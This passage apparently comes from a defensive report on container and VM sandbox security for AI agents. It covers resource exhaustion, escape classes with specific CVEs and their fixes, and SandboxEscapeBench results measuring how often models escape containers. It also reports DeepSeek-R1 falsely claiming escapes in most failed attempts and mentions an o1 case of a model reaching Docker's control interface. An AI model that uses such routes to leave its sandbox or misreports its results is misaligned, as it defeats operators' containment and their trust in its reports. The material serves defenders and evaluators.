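The largest slowdown, 97.3%, involved pending writes. Linux limits the share of memory that can hold data waiting to go to disk, and above that limit, programs that write files have to wait for the disk. In the local test, one container filled the whole allowance, and its neighbour's write speed dropped from 1.2 GB/s to 32.6 MB/s. The first speed is roughly that of memory and the second that of a busy hard disk, so the slowdown should be smaller on a machine with faster storage.

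Cgroup v2 also helps here on file systems that support it, because the kernel applies the threshold to each container's memory as well as to the host's. If the threshold is 20%, a container with 4 GiB of memory can hold about 0.8 GiB of pending data. A 64 GiB host allows about 12.8 GiB in total, so it would take about sixteen such containers to reach the host's limit.

Two of the other problems have changed since the study. Yang and colleagues note that Linux 5.10 no longer makes programs wait for random numbers in the way their attack exploited. And since version 240, systemd, which starts the services on most Linux systems, sets the maximum number of open files to the highest possible value by default. A container that opens too many files then reaches its own memory limit before the host reaches that maximum, because the kernel counts the memory used by open-file records toward the container's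 limit. Some distributions and administrators set the maximum lower, which a defender can check by reading `file-max` on the host.

An operator can limit the number of terminals in each container when mounting the container's terminal file system. Yang and colleagues also recommend stricter system-call filters, per-user limits and monitoring of the host's counters. When they reported the problem to Docker's security team, the team replied that containers can only use the limits the kernel offers. Kernels can in principle offer such limits, as FreeBSD could already limit three of the five comparable objects the researchers examined for each jail, its equivalent of a container.

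gVisor, the userspace kernel, stopped five of the seven attacks. The open-file attack still worked because gVisor opened files on the host on the container's behalf. The connection-tracking attack worked because the container's traffic still passed through the host's network.

WebAssembly is a portable program format that some platforms use instead of containers. Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*, tested two programs that run it, Wasmtime and Wasmer, on Linux 6.8. One misbehaving WebAssembly program could cut the host's disk speed by more than 90%. In one test it used about 10% of the processors while the host's idle time fell by about 25 percentage points. This suggests that the host did work that wasn't counted as the program's, although some of the difference may be time spent waiting for the disk.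 The losses also reflect the set-up's lack of cgroup limits, which an operator can add by running Wasmtime or Wasmer inside a cgroup.

### Competition for memory and caches

The page cache speeds up every container that reads the same files. Suppose two agents run from the same container image. The cached copy of a shared library counts toward the memory limit of the first agent to read it, and the second agent uses that copy without it counting toward its own limit. If the first agent then approaches its limit, the kernel may drop the library from memory, and the second agent has to read it from disk again, even though neither agent has exceeded a limit.

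*Container Resource Allocation versus Performance of Data-intensive Applications on Different Cloud Servers* (Wang, Kar et al., 2023) reviews several weaknesses of this kind. A memory limit caps how much memory a container can use but doesn't reserve any for it. When the host runs short, the kernel can take memory back from any container, even one below its limit. One container that overloads the disk or pushes files out of the page cache can slow all the others.

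The `workingset_refault_file` counter in a container's `memory.stat` counts file data that the kernel dropped from memory and soon had to load again. If it rises only while an agent in another container is busy, that agent is probably the cause. Cgroup v2 lets an operator protect some of a container's memory with `memory.low` or `memory.min`.

Agents that stay within their limits can also slow each other down by competing for processor caches and the memory bus. Wang and colleagues ran speech recognition and data-transfer software in Docker containers, and found that this competition could cause large, erratic slowdowns when several memory-intensive containers shared a server. Ordinary cgroup limits don't cover caches or the memory bus, and virtual machines on the same processor compete for them too. A defender can look for this competition using the processor's counters of cache misses and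 memory traffic. Some server processors can reserve part of the cache for particular workloads. Otherwise, the fix is to put fewer memory-intensive agents on each machine.

### Management services that hold a container's output

A management service often has to read what a container prints, and may hold that output in its own memory. *CVE-2022-31030* (Karp, 2022) describes a flaw of this kind in containerd, a widely used program for running containers. Kubernetes can use containerd's ExecSync function to run a command inside a container and return the result. While ExecSync ran, a program in the container could make containerd use more and more memory, until the host had none left for other workloads.

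The boundary between the container and its management service, containerd, failed. The container's memory limit made no difference because the memory belonged to containerd. Rehak (2022) says in *Bug 2092848 (CVE-2022-31030)* that Kubernetes may use the function for health checks as well as for running commands, so the flaw could matter even if no operator ran a command by hand. Containerd versions 1.5.13 and 1.6.6 fixed the flaw. Karp says that CRI-O, another program that runs containers for Kubernetes, needed a similar fix, and that a security audit uncovered the flaw.

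A defender should check the installed version and watch the daemon's own memory use, which container statistics leave out. The harness's memory use should be checked too. If the harness collects a command's entire output before shortening it for the model, it can run out of memory when an agent prints a very large file. The harness should stop storing output once it reaches a fixed size.

An operator can also limit the management service's memory. This protects the rest of the host, but the OOM killer may then terminate the management service, so it helps to know what would happen to the containers.

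### When a process or a container crashes

When a process crashes, the kernel frees its memory and closes its files, and the rest of the sandbox usually keeps running. The kernel may also produce a core dump, a copy of the process's memory for debugging. The `core_pattern` setting controls core dumps for the entire host, including all its containers. If its value begins with a vertical bar, the kernel passes each dump to a program on the host, as it did with Apport in Gao and colleagues' test.

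The program that receives the core dump often runs as root and processes data from the crashed program, so an agent might also be able to escape through it. Setting the container's core-dump size limit to zero doesn't reliably stop the receiving program from starting, because the kernel doesn't apply that limit in the usual way when it passes a dump to a program.

An operator who doesn't need crash reports from agents can have the kernel write dumps to an ordinary file instead. The crashing process then writes the dump itself, inside its own cgroup, and the size limit works. If the host needs its crash reporter, `core_pipe_limit` caps the number of crashes it handles at once, but the default of zero means no cap. A tester can watch the number of crash-reporter processes and the host's kernel log, which records dumps skipped because of the cap.

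If the container's first process crashes, the whole container stops, and the management service may restart it. Each restart requires new mounts, network settings and log entries. The management service and the kernel do much of this work outside the container's cgroup, so a container that crashes as soon as it starts can keep the management service busy while using almost no resources itself.

Docker and Kubernetes both wait longer after each failed restart, up to a maximum. If that maximum is five minutes, fifty sandboxes in a restart loop still cause ten restarts a minute. The wait also resets once a container has run for a while, so a container that runs that long before each crash may never reach the maximum. A harness that creates a new sandbox after every crash bypasses these waits and needs its own limit on retries. Restart counts reveal a container that keeps restarting, but to detect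 a harness that keeps creating new sandboxes, the defender has to count how many it creates per task.

### When the container daemon crashes

By default, Docker stops running containers when its daemon shuts down. A setting called live restore keeps them running, but the operator can't start, stop or inspect them through Docker until the daemon returns.

Even then, the containers may not run normally for long. Their output goes into a small buffer that the daemon empties. With the daemon gone, the buffer fills, and a program that tries to print more has to wait. A container that prints little might run for hours while one that prints a lot freezes within seconds. A frozen process still exists, so a test that checks only whether the neighbours' processes exist would miss the problem.

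If a machine's node agent stops reporting, Kubernetes eventually treats the machine as unavailable and may start replacements for its pods elsewhere. If the original containers are still running, two copies of the same AI agent could then be working on the same files. The useful measurements are the container daemon's start time, which changes after a crash, and how long the daemon takes to answer a simple request such as listing the containers.

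### When a kernel crashes

A kernel crash inside a virtual machine (the guest) leaves the host running, but the guest doesn't always restart by itself. Linux can be set to halt after a crash, and a halted guest may still hold memory and use processor time on the host. A defender can detect this from the guest's console output or by noticing that the guest has stopped sending a regular signal. The defender can fix it by configuring the guest to restart or shut down after a crash, with a timer on the host that ends the guest if it does neither.

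Many operators run their containers on rented virtual machines. The virtual machine's kernel is the host kernel for those containers, so a kernel crash ends every agent on the machine, even though it affects only one of the cloud provider's guests. With gVisor, each sandbox has its own userspace kernel, and a crash of that kernel ends only that sandbox.

A host kernel crash also stops the management service and any monitoring on that machine, so evidence of the crash has to come from elsewhere, such as a second machine that detects when the host stops sending a signal. After the restart, a changed boot ID confirms that the kernel rebooted, and a saved crash dump may show what the kernel was doing when it crashed.

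After some kernel errors, which Linux developers call oopses, the kernel kills the process that was running and tries to continue. If that process held a lock inside the kernel, any neighbour that needs the lock will wait forever, and even an administrator can't kill the waiting process. A defender can look for processes stuck this way and for a change in the kernel's `tainted` value, which records that an error has occurred. An operator can also have the kernel treat every oops as a full crash, which interrupts every agent on the host but avoids running them on a damaged kernel.

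### When agents share a GPU

Agents that train or run models may share a GPU, a processor suited to many parallel calculations. Their containers all send requests to the same driver, which is part of the host's kernel. The limits on processor time and ordinary memory don't cover the GPU's own memory, so one agent can fill it and cause other agents' next requests to fail.

How far a fault spreads depends on how the agents share the GPU. If they take turns using separate sessions, the driver may be able to end only the faulty session. If a service combines their work into one session, a fault may end that session for all of them. Some GPUs can divide their hardware into partitions, which should contain more faults. In all these cases, a GPU that stops responding may need a reset, and resetting the whole device ends the work of every agent using it.

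An operator should test the exact combination of GPU, driver and sharing method, because a result for one may not hold for another. During the test, the operator should monitor the host's kernel log, where NVIDIA's driver reports faults as Xid errors, and have a neighbour on the same GPU repeat a short calculation with a known answer. The calculation would reveal both a stalled GPU and a wrong result.

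### What a crash leaves behind

The kernel cleans up most of what belongs to a dead process, including ordinary file locks, but it doesn't remove files that programs treat as locks only by convention. Git, for example, creates a file called `index.lock` while it changes a repository's list of tracked files. If an agent's sandbox dies at that moment, the file stays behind, and Git won't make further changes until someone removes it. When several agents share the repository, one crash can stop them all. Locks in shared memory can cause the same problem if the programs weren't designed to recover when a process dies holding the lock.

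Half-written files can do more damage, because they don't always cause an error. An agent that crashes while adding a package to a shared cache may leave an incomplete copy, and another agent may install it hours later. Programs can avoid this by writing to a temporary file and renaming it when it is complete. Giving each agent its own copy of the cache, or read-only access to a shared one, also removes the problem, though separate copies take up some disk space and read-only access is less convenient.

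Mounts, the connections between a file system and a place in the directory tree, can outlast the container too. If another process on the host still holds a reference to one, the management service may fail to delete the container's files. Deleted cgroups can also remain in kernel memory until the data counted against them is freed. One leftover is harmless, but they can add up when an evaluation creates thousands of sandboxes a day.

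None of these leftovers shows up in the crashed agent's own statistics. To find them, a defender can list the host's mounts, network interfaces and shared files before a test and again after the clean-up. The defender can also compare `nr_dying_descendants` in the parent cgroup's `cgroup.stat`, which counts the deleted cgroups that remain. Comparing names can miss an incomplete shared file, but checksums will detect it if the defender knows what the complete file should contain.

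## Which classes of container escape should the tests cover?

Most escape tests don't require an actual escape. A defender can usually learn enough by reading a setting or version number, or by trying a harmless operation that the sandbox should refuse.

*A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 200 weaknesses into five layers: orchestration, application, engine and runtime, host and kernel, and hardware. Marchand and colleagues built their escape benchmark on these layers but left out application and hardware. Application flaws depend on which program the container runs, and an agent with a shell can run its own code in the container anyway. Hardware flaws need special equipment and precise timing, which makes them hard to test in a standard way.

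Two further classes of escape don't fit neatly into one layer. One uses programs that the host runs when a container's process dies, and the other uses trusted programs on the host that act on files the agent wrote.

### Excessive privileges and exposed host interfaces

Some escapes need no software bug because the operator has given the container too much access. The most important settings to check are listed below.

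| Setting | What the agent gains | Check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | All administrator capabilities and the host's devices, including its disks | Read the running container's configuration; confirm that it can't see the host's disks | Turn it off and grant only the device or capability needed |
| Container daemon's socket | Power to start containers with any settings | Look for the socket among the mounts; confirm that the daemon doesn't answer over the network | Remove it |
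| Writable host folder | Control of any host programs or settings kept there | List the mounts and which are writable | Share only the task's folder, read-only where possible |
| Host's process namespace | A view of host processes and, through them, the host's files | Confirm that host processes are invisible | Give the container its own namespace |
| Host's network namespace | Access to services meant only for local programs | Compare network interfaces with the host's | Give the container its own network |
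| `CAP_SYS_MODULE` | Power to load code into the kernel | Read the capabilities of the container's processes | Drop it |
| `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH` | Power to read files regardless of permissions | Read the capabilities of the container's processes | Drop it |

In 2014, a researcher used the last entry in one of the earliest public Docker escapes, showing that a container with this capability could read files on the host. Docker 1.0 stopped granting the capability by default. The o1 case described earlier, in which a model reached Docker's control interface over the network, belongs to the second row.

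Writable folders are easy to overlook because operators often need to share files with an agent. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers in Kubernetes* (2024) gives the example of a container that can write to the host's program or settings folders. Such a container could install malicious software on the host or weaken its security configuration, and the kernel would treat every write as legitimate.

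Many software projects build and start containers as part of their tests, so a coding agent may need to run containers inside its sandbox. The quickest ways to allow this are to pass the host's Docker socket into the sandbox or to run the sandbox in privileged mode, but either one removes most of the isolation between the sandbox and the host. It is safer to give the agent a virtual machine with its own Docker daemon inside.

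A defender should inspect the running container rather than the file that describes it, since a harness may add options when it starts a sandbox. Sysdig, a security company, recommends dropping every capability and adding back only the necessary ones. In Kubernetes, it also recommends running as an ordinary user and blocking processes from gaining privileges later. An administrator can have Kubernetes reject any pod configured to use privileged mode or a host folder. A defender can test that rule by submitting such a pod as a dry run, which Kubernetes checks but never starts.

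### Orchestration errors

Kubernetes normally gives each pod a service account, an identity that programs in the pod can use to send requests to the cluster's control interface. The account's credentials are in a file inside the container, where an agent can read them.

Here, the boundary between the sandbox and the management service fails. If the service account is allowed to create pods and no policy restricts their contents, the agent can obtain a pod with privileges that its own pod lacks. The limits on the agent's own container then hardly matter. Permission to read the cluster's stored secrets is also dangerous because they may include passwords for other systems.

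Kubernetes can list everything an account is allowed to do, so a defender can check its permissions without attempting any of the actions. Most agent sandboxes never need to contact Kubernetes, so the fix is to stop Kubernetes from placing credentials in the pod and to block network traffic from the pod to the control interface. A sandbox that does need access should get a role that permits only the actions it uses.

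Network settings can also expose services that their developers thought were private. In CVE-2020-8558, a setting made by a Kubernetes component let neighbouring machines reach services that were supposed to accept connections only from the same machine. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) A defender can check the Kubernetes version and confirm that an ordinary connection from a neighbouring machine fails. The fix is to update Kubernetes and require a login even for local services.

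### Bugs in the container runtime

A container runtime is the program that sets up a container's namespaces, mounts and limits, then starts its first process. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes commonly use runc. A runtime has to use host privileges to handle files that the container may control, and its bugs tend to arise from that combination.

Reeves, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, studied 59 CVEs published between January 2016 and March 2021 across 11 container runtimes. They set aside seven denial-of-service flaws and two duplicates, then searched for public exploits for the other 50. They found exploits for 28 CVEs, 13 of which led to an escape. Some exploits covered several CVEs, so there were nine separate exploits for the 13.

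In all nine, some component of the host had become accessible inside the container. The researchers found three causes, each behind three of the exploits:

- The runtime left open a file descriptor, a process's handle on an open file, that led to something on the host.
- The runtime failed to control access to one of its own components, such as a control socket.
- A program from the host ran inside the container's environment, where the container could influence what it loaded or which files it followed.

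Reeves and colleagues then tested the user namespace as a defence against all nine. It maps root inside the container to an ordinary user on the host, so the container still cannot access a host component that is exposed to it. This stopped seven of the nine. In the other two, a host program running as root acted on files that the container controlled, so the container's lack of privileges on the host made no difference.

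Nine exploits are a small sample, and it includes only published ones. Still, the result gives defenders checks that don't depend on any single CVE. They can list the open files, sockets and mounts visible inside a fresh sandbox and account for every one that leads to the host. They can also confirm that root in the container has a different user ID on the host. The study excluded denial of service, so it doesn't help much with resource exhaustion.

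One of the two surviving exploits involved Docker's function for copying files between a container and the host (CVE-2018-15664). Many harnesses use this function to collect an agent's results. Pausing or stopping the container before copying prevents its processes from changing files during the copy.

The best-known flaw in the study is CVE-2019-5736, which affected runc up to version 1.0-rc6. A process running as root in a container could overwrite the runc program on the host, and the altered program ran with the host's privileges the next time someone used it. A user namespace blocks the attack, and updating runc fixes the flaw. Comparing the checksum of the host's runc program before and after a test would reveal the change.

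*Bulkhead* (2026) lists container flaws of a related type, path traversal, in which a program follows a file path out of the folder it should have stayed in. Sometimes the program misreads the path, and sometimes it checks the path correctly but the container changes what the path points to before the program uses it. Of the first 20 flaws in the list, dated 2017 to 2024, 13 arise before the container has started. A test that only examines a running container would miss those, so the version check has to cover every program that helps start a container.

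Three of the 2024 entries are flaws in NVIDIA software that operators use to give containers access to GPUs. The list also includes a 2023 flaw in Auto-GPT, an early AI agent program, so a defender should also check how the harness itself handles file paths.

### The runc flaws of November 2025

In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) disclosed three flaws in runc on behalf of its developers. Each flaw allowed an attacker to cause writes to kernel settings that runc should have kept out of the container's reach. Some of those settings can halt the host, and one specifies which program the host runs when a process crashes. An attacker could therefore use the same flaw to crash the host or escape the container completely, depending on which setting they chose.

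All three depend on starting a container with specially chosen mounts. An agent that only runs commands in a container somebody else prepared can't choose the mounts, but one that writes a Dockerfile, the recipe for building a container image, may be able to, because Dockerfiles can specify mounts. A coding agent asked to repair a project's build might write a Dockerfile as part of its normal work. If the harness builds it on the host, the risk depends on the host's version of runc.

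The fixed versions are 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Operators who can't update immediately can partly protect themselves, but the available protections differ by flaw. AppArmor and SELinux, listed in the table, are kernel features that restrict which files a program may use, even if it runs as root.

| Protection | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace | Helps | Helps | Not listed |
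| Ordinary user in the container | Helps | Helps | Not listed |
| Runtime without root privileges | Not listed | Not listed | Blocks most of the unwanted writes |
| Default AppArmor profile | Helps if used alone | No | No |
| Default SELinux policy | No | Should help if used alone | Not against the full attack |

The condition "used alone" matters because the third flaw can switch off the restrictions of AppArmor and SELinux, so an attacker who combines it with either of the other flaws gets past both. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), an overview from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, gives a single list of protections for all three flaws. A defender who relied on that list could mistakenly believe that a user namespace also dealt with the third flaw.

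CNCF also says that an attacker who escapes one container in Kubernetes may gain control of the kubelet, and with it all the other pods on the machine, and might then compromise the cluster. All three flaws have a severity score of 7.3 out of 10, but Sarai explains that the scores consider runc by itself and would probably be much higher for a service such as Docker or Kubernetes.

In early patches for the repair, which some vendors received, runc gave up after 32 attempts to open a file safely if other programs kept renaming files or changing mounts. On a busy machine, some containers then failed to start, with a message about a possible attack. Sarai put the worst case at about 3%, based on a deliberately harsh test on a laptop. The released versions retry for longer. A tester who sees this message during a load test should check the runc version before concluding that an agent attempted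 an attack.

A version check also has to cover the copy of runc that the host actually uses. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five sandbox products for AI-written code, including Daytona, which runs code in containers. Daytona's standard installation brought runc 1.3.5, which contains the 2025 fixes. But an operator who installed runc from Ubuntu's packages instead would have got a version without them, because Ubuntu had judged the changes too intrusive to add.

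Other runtimes need their own checks. According to Sarai, crun and youki had similar flaws. LXC's developers don't treat such flaws in their container system as security issues, because they regard any container without a user namespace as insecure.

### Kernel bugs

A bug in the shared kernel can defeat every restriction on a container. To exploit it, the agent needs access to the faulty part of the kernel but no special settings.

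Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), a well-known example, let a process overwrite files it had permission only to read, including files that a container shared with other containers or the host. The bug appeared in Linux 5.8, and kernel developers fixed it in 2022.

In 2026, a bug called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) affected far more kernels. It was in AF_ALG, an interface through which ordinary programs can ask the kernel to encrypt or decrypt data. In Linux 4.14, developers changed part of this interface to write its results over its input instead of into separate memory. Because the input and output came from different places, an ordinary process could exploit this change to become root. *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)*, from the Swiss IT company Linuxfabrik, reports reproducing the bug on two versions of Rocky Linux and adds that it also allows an escape to the host in container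 set-ups.

The patch mostly undoes the earlier change, so the kernel goes back to using separate memory. Debian's *CVE-2026-31431* reproduces the developers' explanation that working in place had no benefit there. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* advises administrators to install the patch and reboot. Until the reboot, the machine keeps running the old kernel even though its package list shows the new one, so a defender should check which kernel is running.

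Here too, a kernel's version number may not show whether it is vulnerable. A notice on Openwall's widely read security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) gave 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 as the first fixed versions. A reply archived at oss-sec pointed out that none of the older kernel series had a fix at the time. Linux distributions often add a fix to an older kernel without adopting the newer version number, so a kernel numbered 6.12 could be safe or vulnerable. The distribution's security notice shows whether its kernel has the fix.

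The same reply also corrected the notice's suggested workaround, which was to disable the kernel module that contained the bug. This has no effect on some common enterprise kernels, where the code is built in. A better check is to try to open an AF_ALG socket from inside the sandbox and confirm that the kernel refuses. Opening one is harmless. A system-call filter can block these sockets on any kernel, and few agents need them.

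The kernel's developers have since begun to retire the AF_ALG interface. A developer reported on Openwall that its maintainer had accepted a patch marking it as deprecated. The developer had also sent a patch to remove its zero-copy support.

News reports describe several more kernel bugs from 2026. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that an automated system from the security company XBOW found CVE-2026-72018 in networking code that once ran only on IBM mainframes. To exploit it, a process needs `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, the capability to administer the network. Kernel developers released a patch in July. A test can check which sandboxes hold that capability, and the fix is to update the kernel and drop the capability wherever possible. Another company, Depthfirst, disclosed a container escape, CVE-2026-80521, in August and said some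 weeks later that the latest Ubuntu release still had no patch.

Depthfirst concludes that containers are no longer a security boundary, and cites 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That number is a poor measure of the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and few of these bugs would let a process escape its container. Slow patching is a better argument, because if AI models can turn a published fix into a working exploit within hours, as the company claims, a distribution that takes weeks to ship the fix leaves its users exposed for most of that time.

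Reducing how much of the kernel an agent can reach also protects against bugs that nobody has found yet. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested 14 kernel features that known exploits have used. Code in Daytona's containers could reach 11 of them on the host's kernel, while code under gVisor could reach only 5. Reaching a feature doesn't mean an exploit would succeed. Code in the study's virtual machines could reach between 7 and 12, but these counts aren't comparable with Daytona's because the requests mostly go to the virtual machine's own kernel.

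### Programs the host runs when a container's process dies

The Linux kernel can start a program on the host when a process crashes, as the earlier Apport example showed. Sarai notes that these crash handlers run outside all namespaces, with full host privileges. With the older version of cgroups, the kernel can also start a program on the host when the last process in a cgroup exits. If an agent can choose which program the kernel starts, it can run that program on the host by crashing or exiting.

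CVE-2022-0492 involved `release_agent`, a setting that names the program to run when a cgroup becomes empty. The kernel failed to check that whoever changed the setting had administrator powers on the host. A container process could create a new user namespace, gain administrator powers within it, and use those to change the setting. The patch requires the capability `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the host's own user namespace.

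This patch doesn't protect a privileged container, which normally holds that capability. Running a container inside a user namespace reduces its powers on the host, but allowing its processes to create more user namespaces gives them access to kernel code that they otherwise couldn't use. Operators should generally run containers in a user namespace and block them from creating others. Cgroup v2 removes the `release_agent` setting and instead reports empty cgroups through a file that other programs can watch.

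CVE-2022-0811, a flaw in CRI-O, let a pod change kernel settings for the whole host, including `core_pattern`, which names the crash handler. Kubernetes lets pods request certain kernel settings that affect only the pod itself, but from version 1.19 onward CRI-O didn't check these requests properly. An attacker needed permission to create pods with such requests. The patched versions validate the requests, and administrators can also configure Kubernetes to refuse pods that make them.

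A defender can test either setting by trying to write its current value back from inside the container. The write should fail, and if it succeeds, the value stays the same, so the test does no harm. The defender should also read both settings on the host and confirm that each contains the expected program or none.

A resilience test that crashes a process triggers the crash handler, and one that ends every process in a container may trigger the `release_agent` program. If an agent has already tampered with either setting, the test itself would complete the escape. Testers should therefore compare both settings with their known values before and after each crash test.

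### Trusted host programs that act on an agent's files

An agent can also get code to run on the host without breaking any container boundary. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes Pillar Security's research on the AI coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe. A 2026 blog post of the same name reports seven findings: three in Cursor, two in Antigravity, and one each in Codex and Gemini CLI.

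The agent was deliberately given access to the project folder so it could edit the code there. But the user's editor and other tools read the same folder from outside the sandbox. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* mentions a Python extension that looks for a Python interpreter and a Git integration that scans the repository. If such a tool takes instructions from the folder, the agent can influence what the tool does with the user's privileges.

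According to The Next Web, three vendors released patches, while Google downgraded the two reports it received. Whether these cases count as escapes depends partly on the definition. If the operator meant to prevent the agent from running anything outside the sandbox, the agent has escaped, even though every namespace and filter worked correctly.

Tests of the container alone can't detect this. A defender needs to find out which host programs read files that the agent can write, for example by recording file access on the host while an agent works. On an evaluation server, these might include the scoring program, a backup service or a viewer for the results. The defender then needs to know whether a file's contents can make any of these programs start another program or load code. A scorer that imports the agent's Python module runs the agent's code, while one that only reads a number from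 a text file carries little risk.

The most reliable fix is to run such programs inside the sandbox, or in a second one, and pass only plain data to the host. If that isn't practical, the operator can make the configuration files for Git and the editor read-only for the agent, and the defender can test that the agent can't change them. Updating the coding tool fixes the reported cases but may leave similar ones in other extensions.

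### Hypervisor and hardware flaws

Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as a bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. An agent then has to get through two different boundaries.

Baviskar and colleagues give examples of hypervisor flaws in QEMU that could let attackers overflow memory in the software that emulates a graphics card and a network card. An operator can reduce this risk by removing emulated devices the agent doesn't need. Cybernews reports that one researcher found four flaws in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and that a critical KVM bug earned its discoverer $250,000.

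A configuration check can catch some mistakes in this class. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Arrakis, a product they studied, gave ordinary programs inside the sandbox access to the control device for creating virtual machines. They also found that e2b's self-hosted version still installed a release of Firecracker, its virtual machine software, that the developers had chosen 399 days earlier. A defender can look for such a device and compare the installed version with the project's security notices.

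But checking a hypervisor's settings and version can't rule out undiscovered flaws. A short list of known flaws isn't reassuring by itself either, because it may mean that nobody has looked hard enough. libkrun, the software behind another of the five products, had no published CVEs, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it unranked on that measure because it also had no regular automated bug-hunting and no academic study.

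Defenders can inspect even less when the flaw is in hardware. Some processors can leak data between programs, or between virtual machines, through traces left in their caches and other shared parts. Linux reports which known flaws affect the processor and whether protections are active, and a defender can confirm that the latest processor updates are in place. These checks cover only flaws the kernel's developers already know about. For an agent whose escape would be especially harmful, the remaining option is to run it on a physical machine that holds nothing else of value.

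## What have tests with AI agents found?

Most published tests with AI agents measure whether an agent can escape its sandbox. The most detailed is SandboxEscapeBench, published in March 2026 by Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They later added results for newer models, and in those runs they also recorded how often agents crashed their own sandboxes, which bears more directly on the safety of a host and its other agents.

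### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The benchmark uses a nested sandbox, in which the sandbox under test runs inside a second, stronger one. A virtual machine acts as the host, and the agent's commands run in a container or Kubernetes pod inside it. The virtual machine's file system holds a short text file that nothing in the container should be able to read. An agent that submits the file's text has escaped from the container, but it is still inside the virtual machine and should not be able to reach the computer running the harness. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes the virtual machine as hardened.

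Each of the 18 tasks contains a planted weakness from one of the classes in the previous section. Four are in orchestration, eight in the container runtime or its settings, and six in the kernel layer. All the weaknesses have known exploits. The researchers gave a model the solution to each task to check that the task could be solved. One security expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5. A professional would need less than ten minutes for a level 1 task, usually an obvious misconfiguration, and one to two hours for a level 5 task. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two levels.

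The agent gets a shell, and in most tasks it has root privileges inside the container. It is told that it is in a container and should find a way out, but not which weakness to look for. It can reach the network but has no search tool, and nobody monitors it or tries to stop it. In the first round, each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

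### The first results

The first round covered nine models. The table gives success rates for three of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% (80–100) | 100% (80–100) | 67% (42–85) |
| 2 | 3 | 100% (77–100) | 100% (80–100) | 40% (20–64) |
| 3 | 7 | 41% (26–58) | 41% (26–58) | 0% (0–10) |
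| 4 | 2 | 0% (0–32) | 0% (0–28) | 0% (0–28) |
| 5 | 3 | 14% (4–40) | 0% (0–20) | 0% (0–20) |

The larger models escaped every time from containers that were privileged, had the Docker socket inside or had a writable host folder. AISI notes that these mistakes are easy to make in developer tools and hastily built evaluation harnesses. It also says that every successful escape relied on a previously disclosed vulnerability, so no agent had yet escaped through a flaw it discovered itself.

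The 41% at level 3 is an average over tasks with very different success rates, so it isn't these models' chance of success against any particular weakness. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts at three of the level 3 tasks and never at the other four. A different choice of tasks could have given a very different average, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect that because it treats all the attempts as independent. Five failures in five attempts at a task are also weak evidence that a model can't solve it, since the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends up to 43%.

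The paper's main text reports no successes at levels 4 and 5, but its full results list two successes for Opus 4.5 in five attempts at one level 5 task. The model had found an unintended way to solve that task during development, which may explain the difference.

The paper also gives three overall figures for Opus 4.5: 49% in the first results, 56% in the update and 52% in the full results. The full results contain 44 successes in 84 attempts, or 52%. Six of the planned 90 attempts are missing, apparently because of errors, and counting them as failures gives 49%. The 56% matches the share of tasks that the model solved at least once (10 of 18), although the paper calls it a percentage of "samples", its word for attempts, probably by mistake.

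Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the average success rate by a roughly constant amount. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an agent, or someone directing one, can afford to try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one escape in ten attempts is 89%.

In a separate experiment, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded much sooner when the researchers told them which weakness to exploit. With larger budgets, the hints made little difference to GPT-5 but roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks. An agent that can look up published flaws in the software around it is probably closer to this case than to the main test.

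A low score didn't always mean a lack of ability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, while the older GPT-5 succeeded in 50%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made GPT-5.2 a weaker agent. But it also stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of the failed attempts they examined, and almost half of its attempts contained language resembling a refusal, a reluctance that defenders can't count on.

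DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed attempts that the researchers examined, and it submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per attempt. The benchmark compares each answer with the text in the file. A test that relied on the agent's own account would have recorded many escapes that never happened.

### Newer models and a larger budget

For the update, the researchers raised the budget to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original. The text mentions five new models, but the results name only four.

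| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% (76–91) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% (57–77) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% (55–75) |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% (54–74) |

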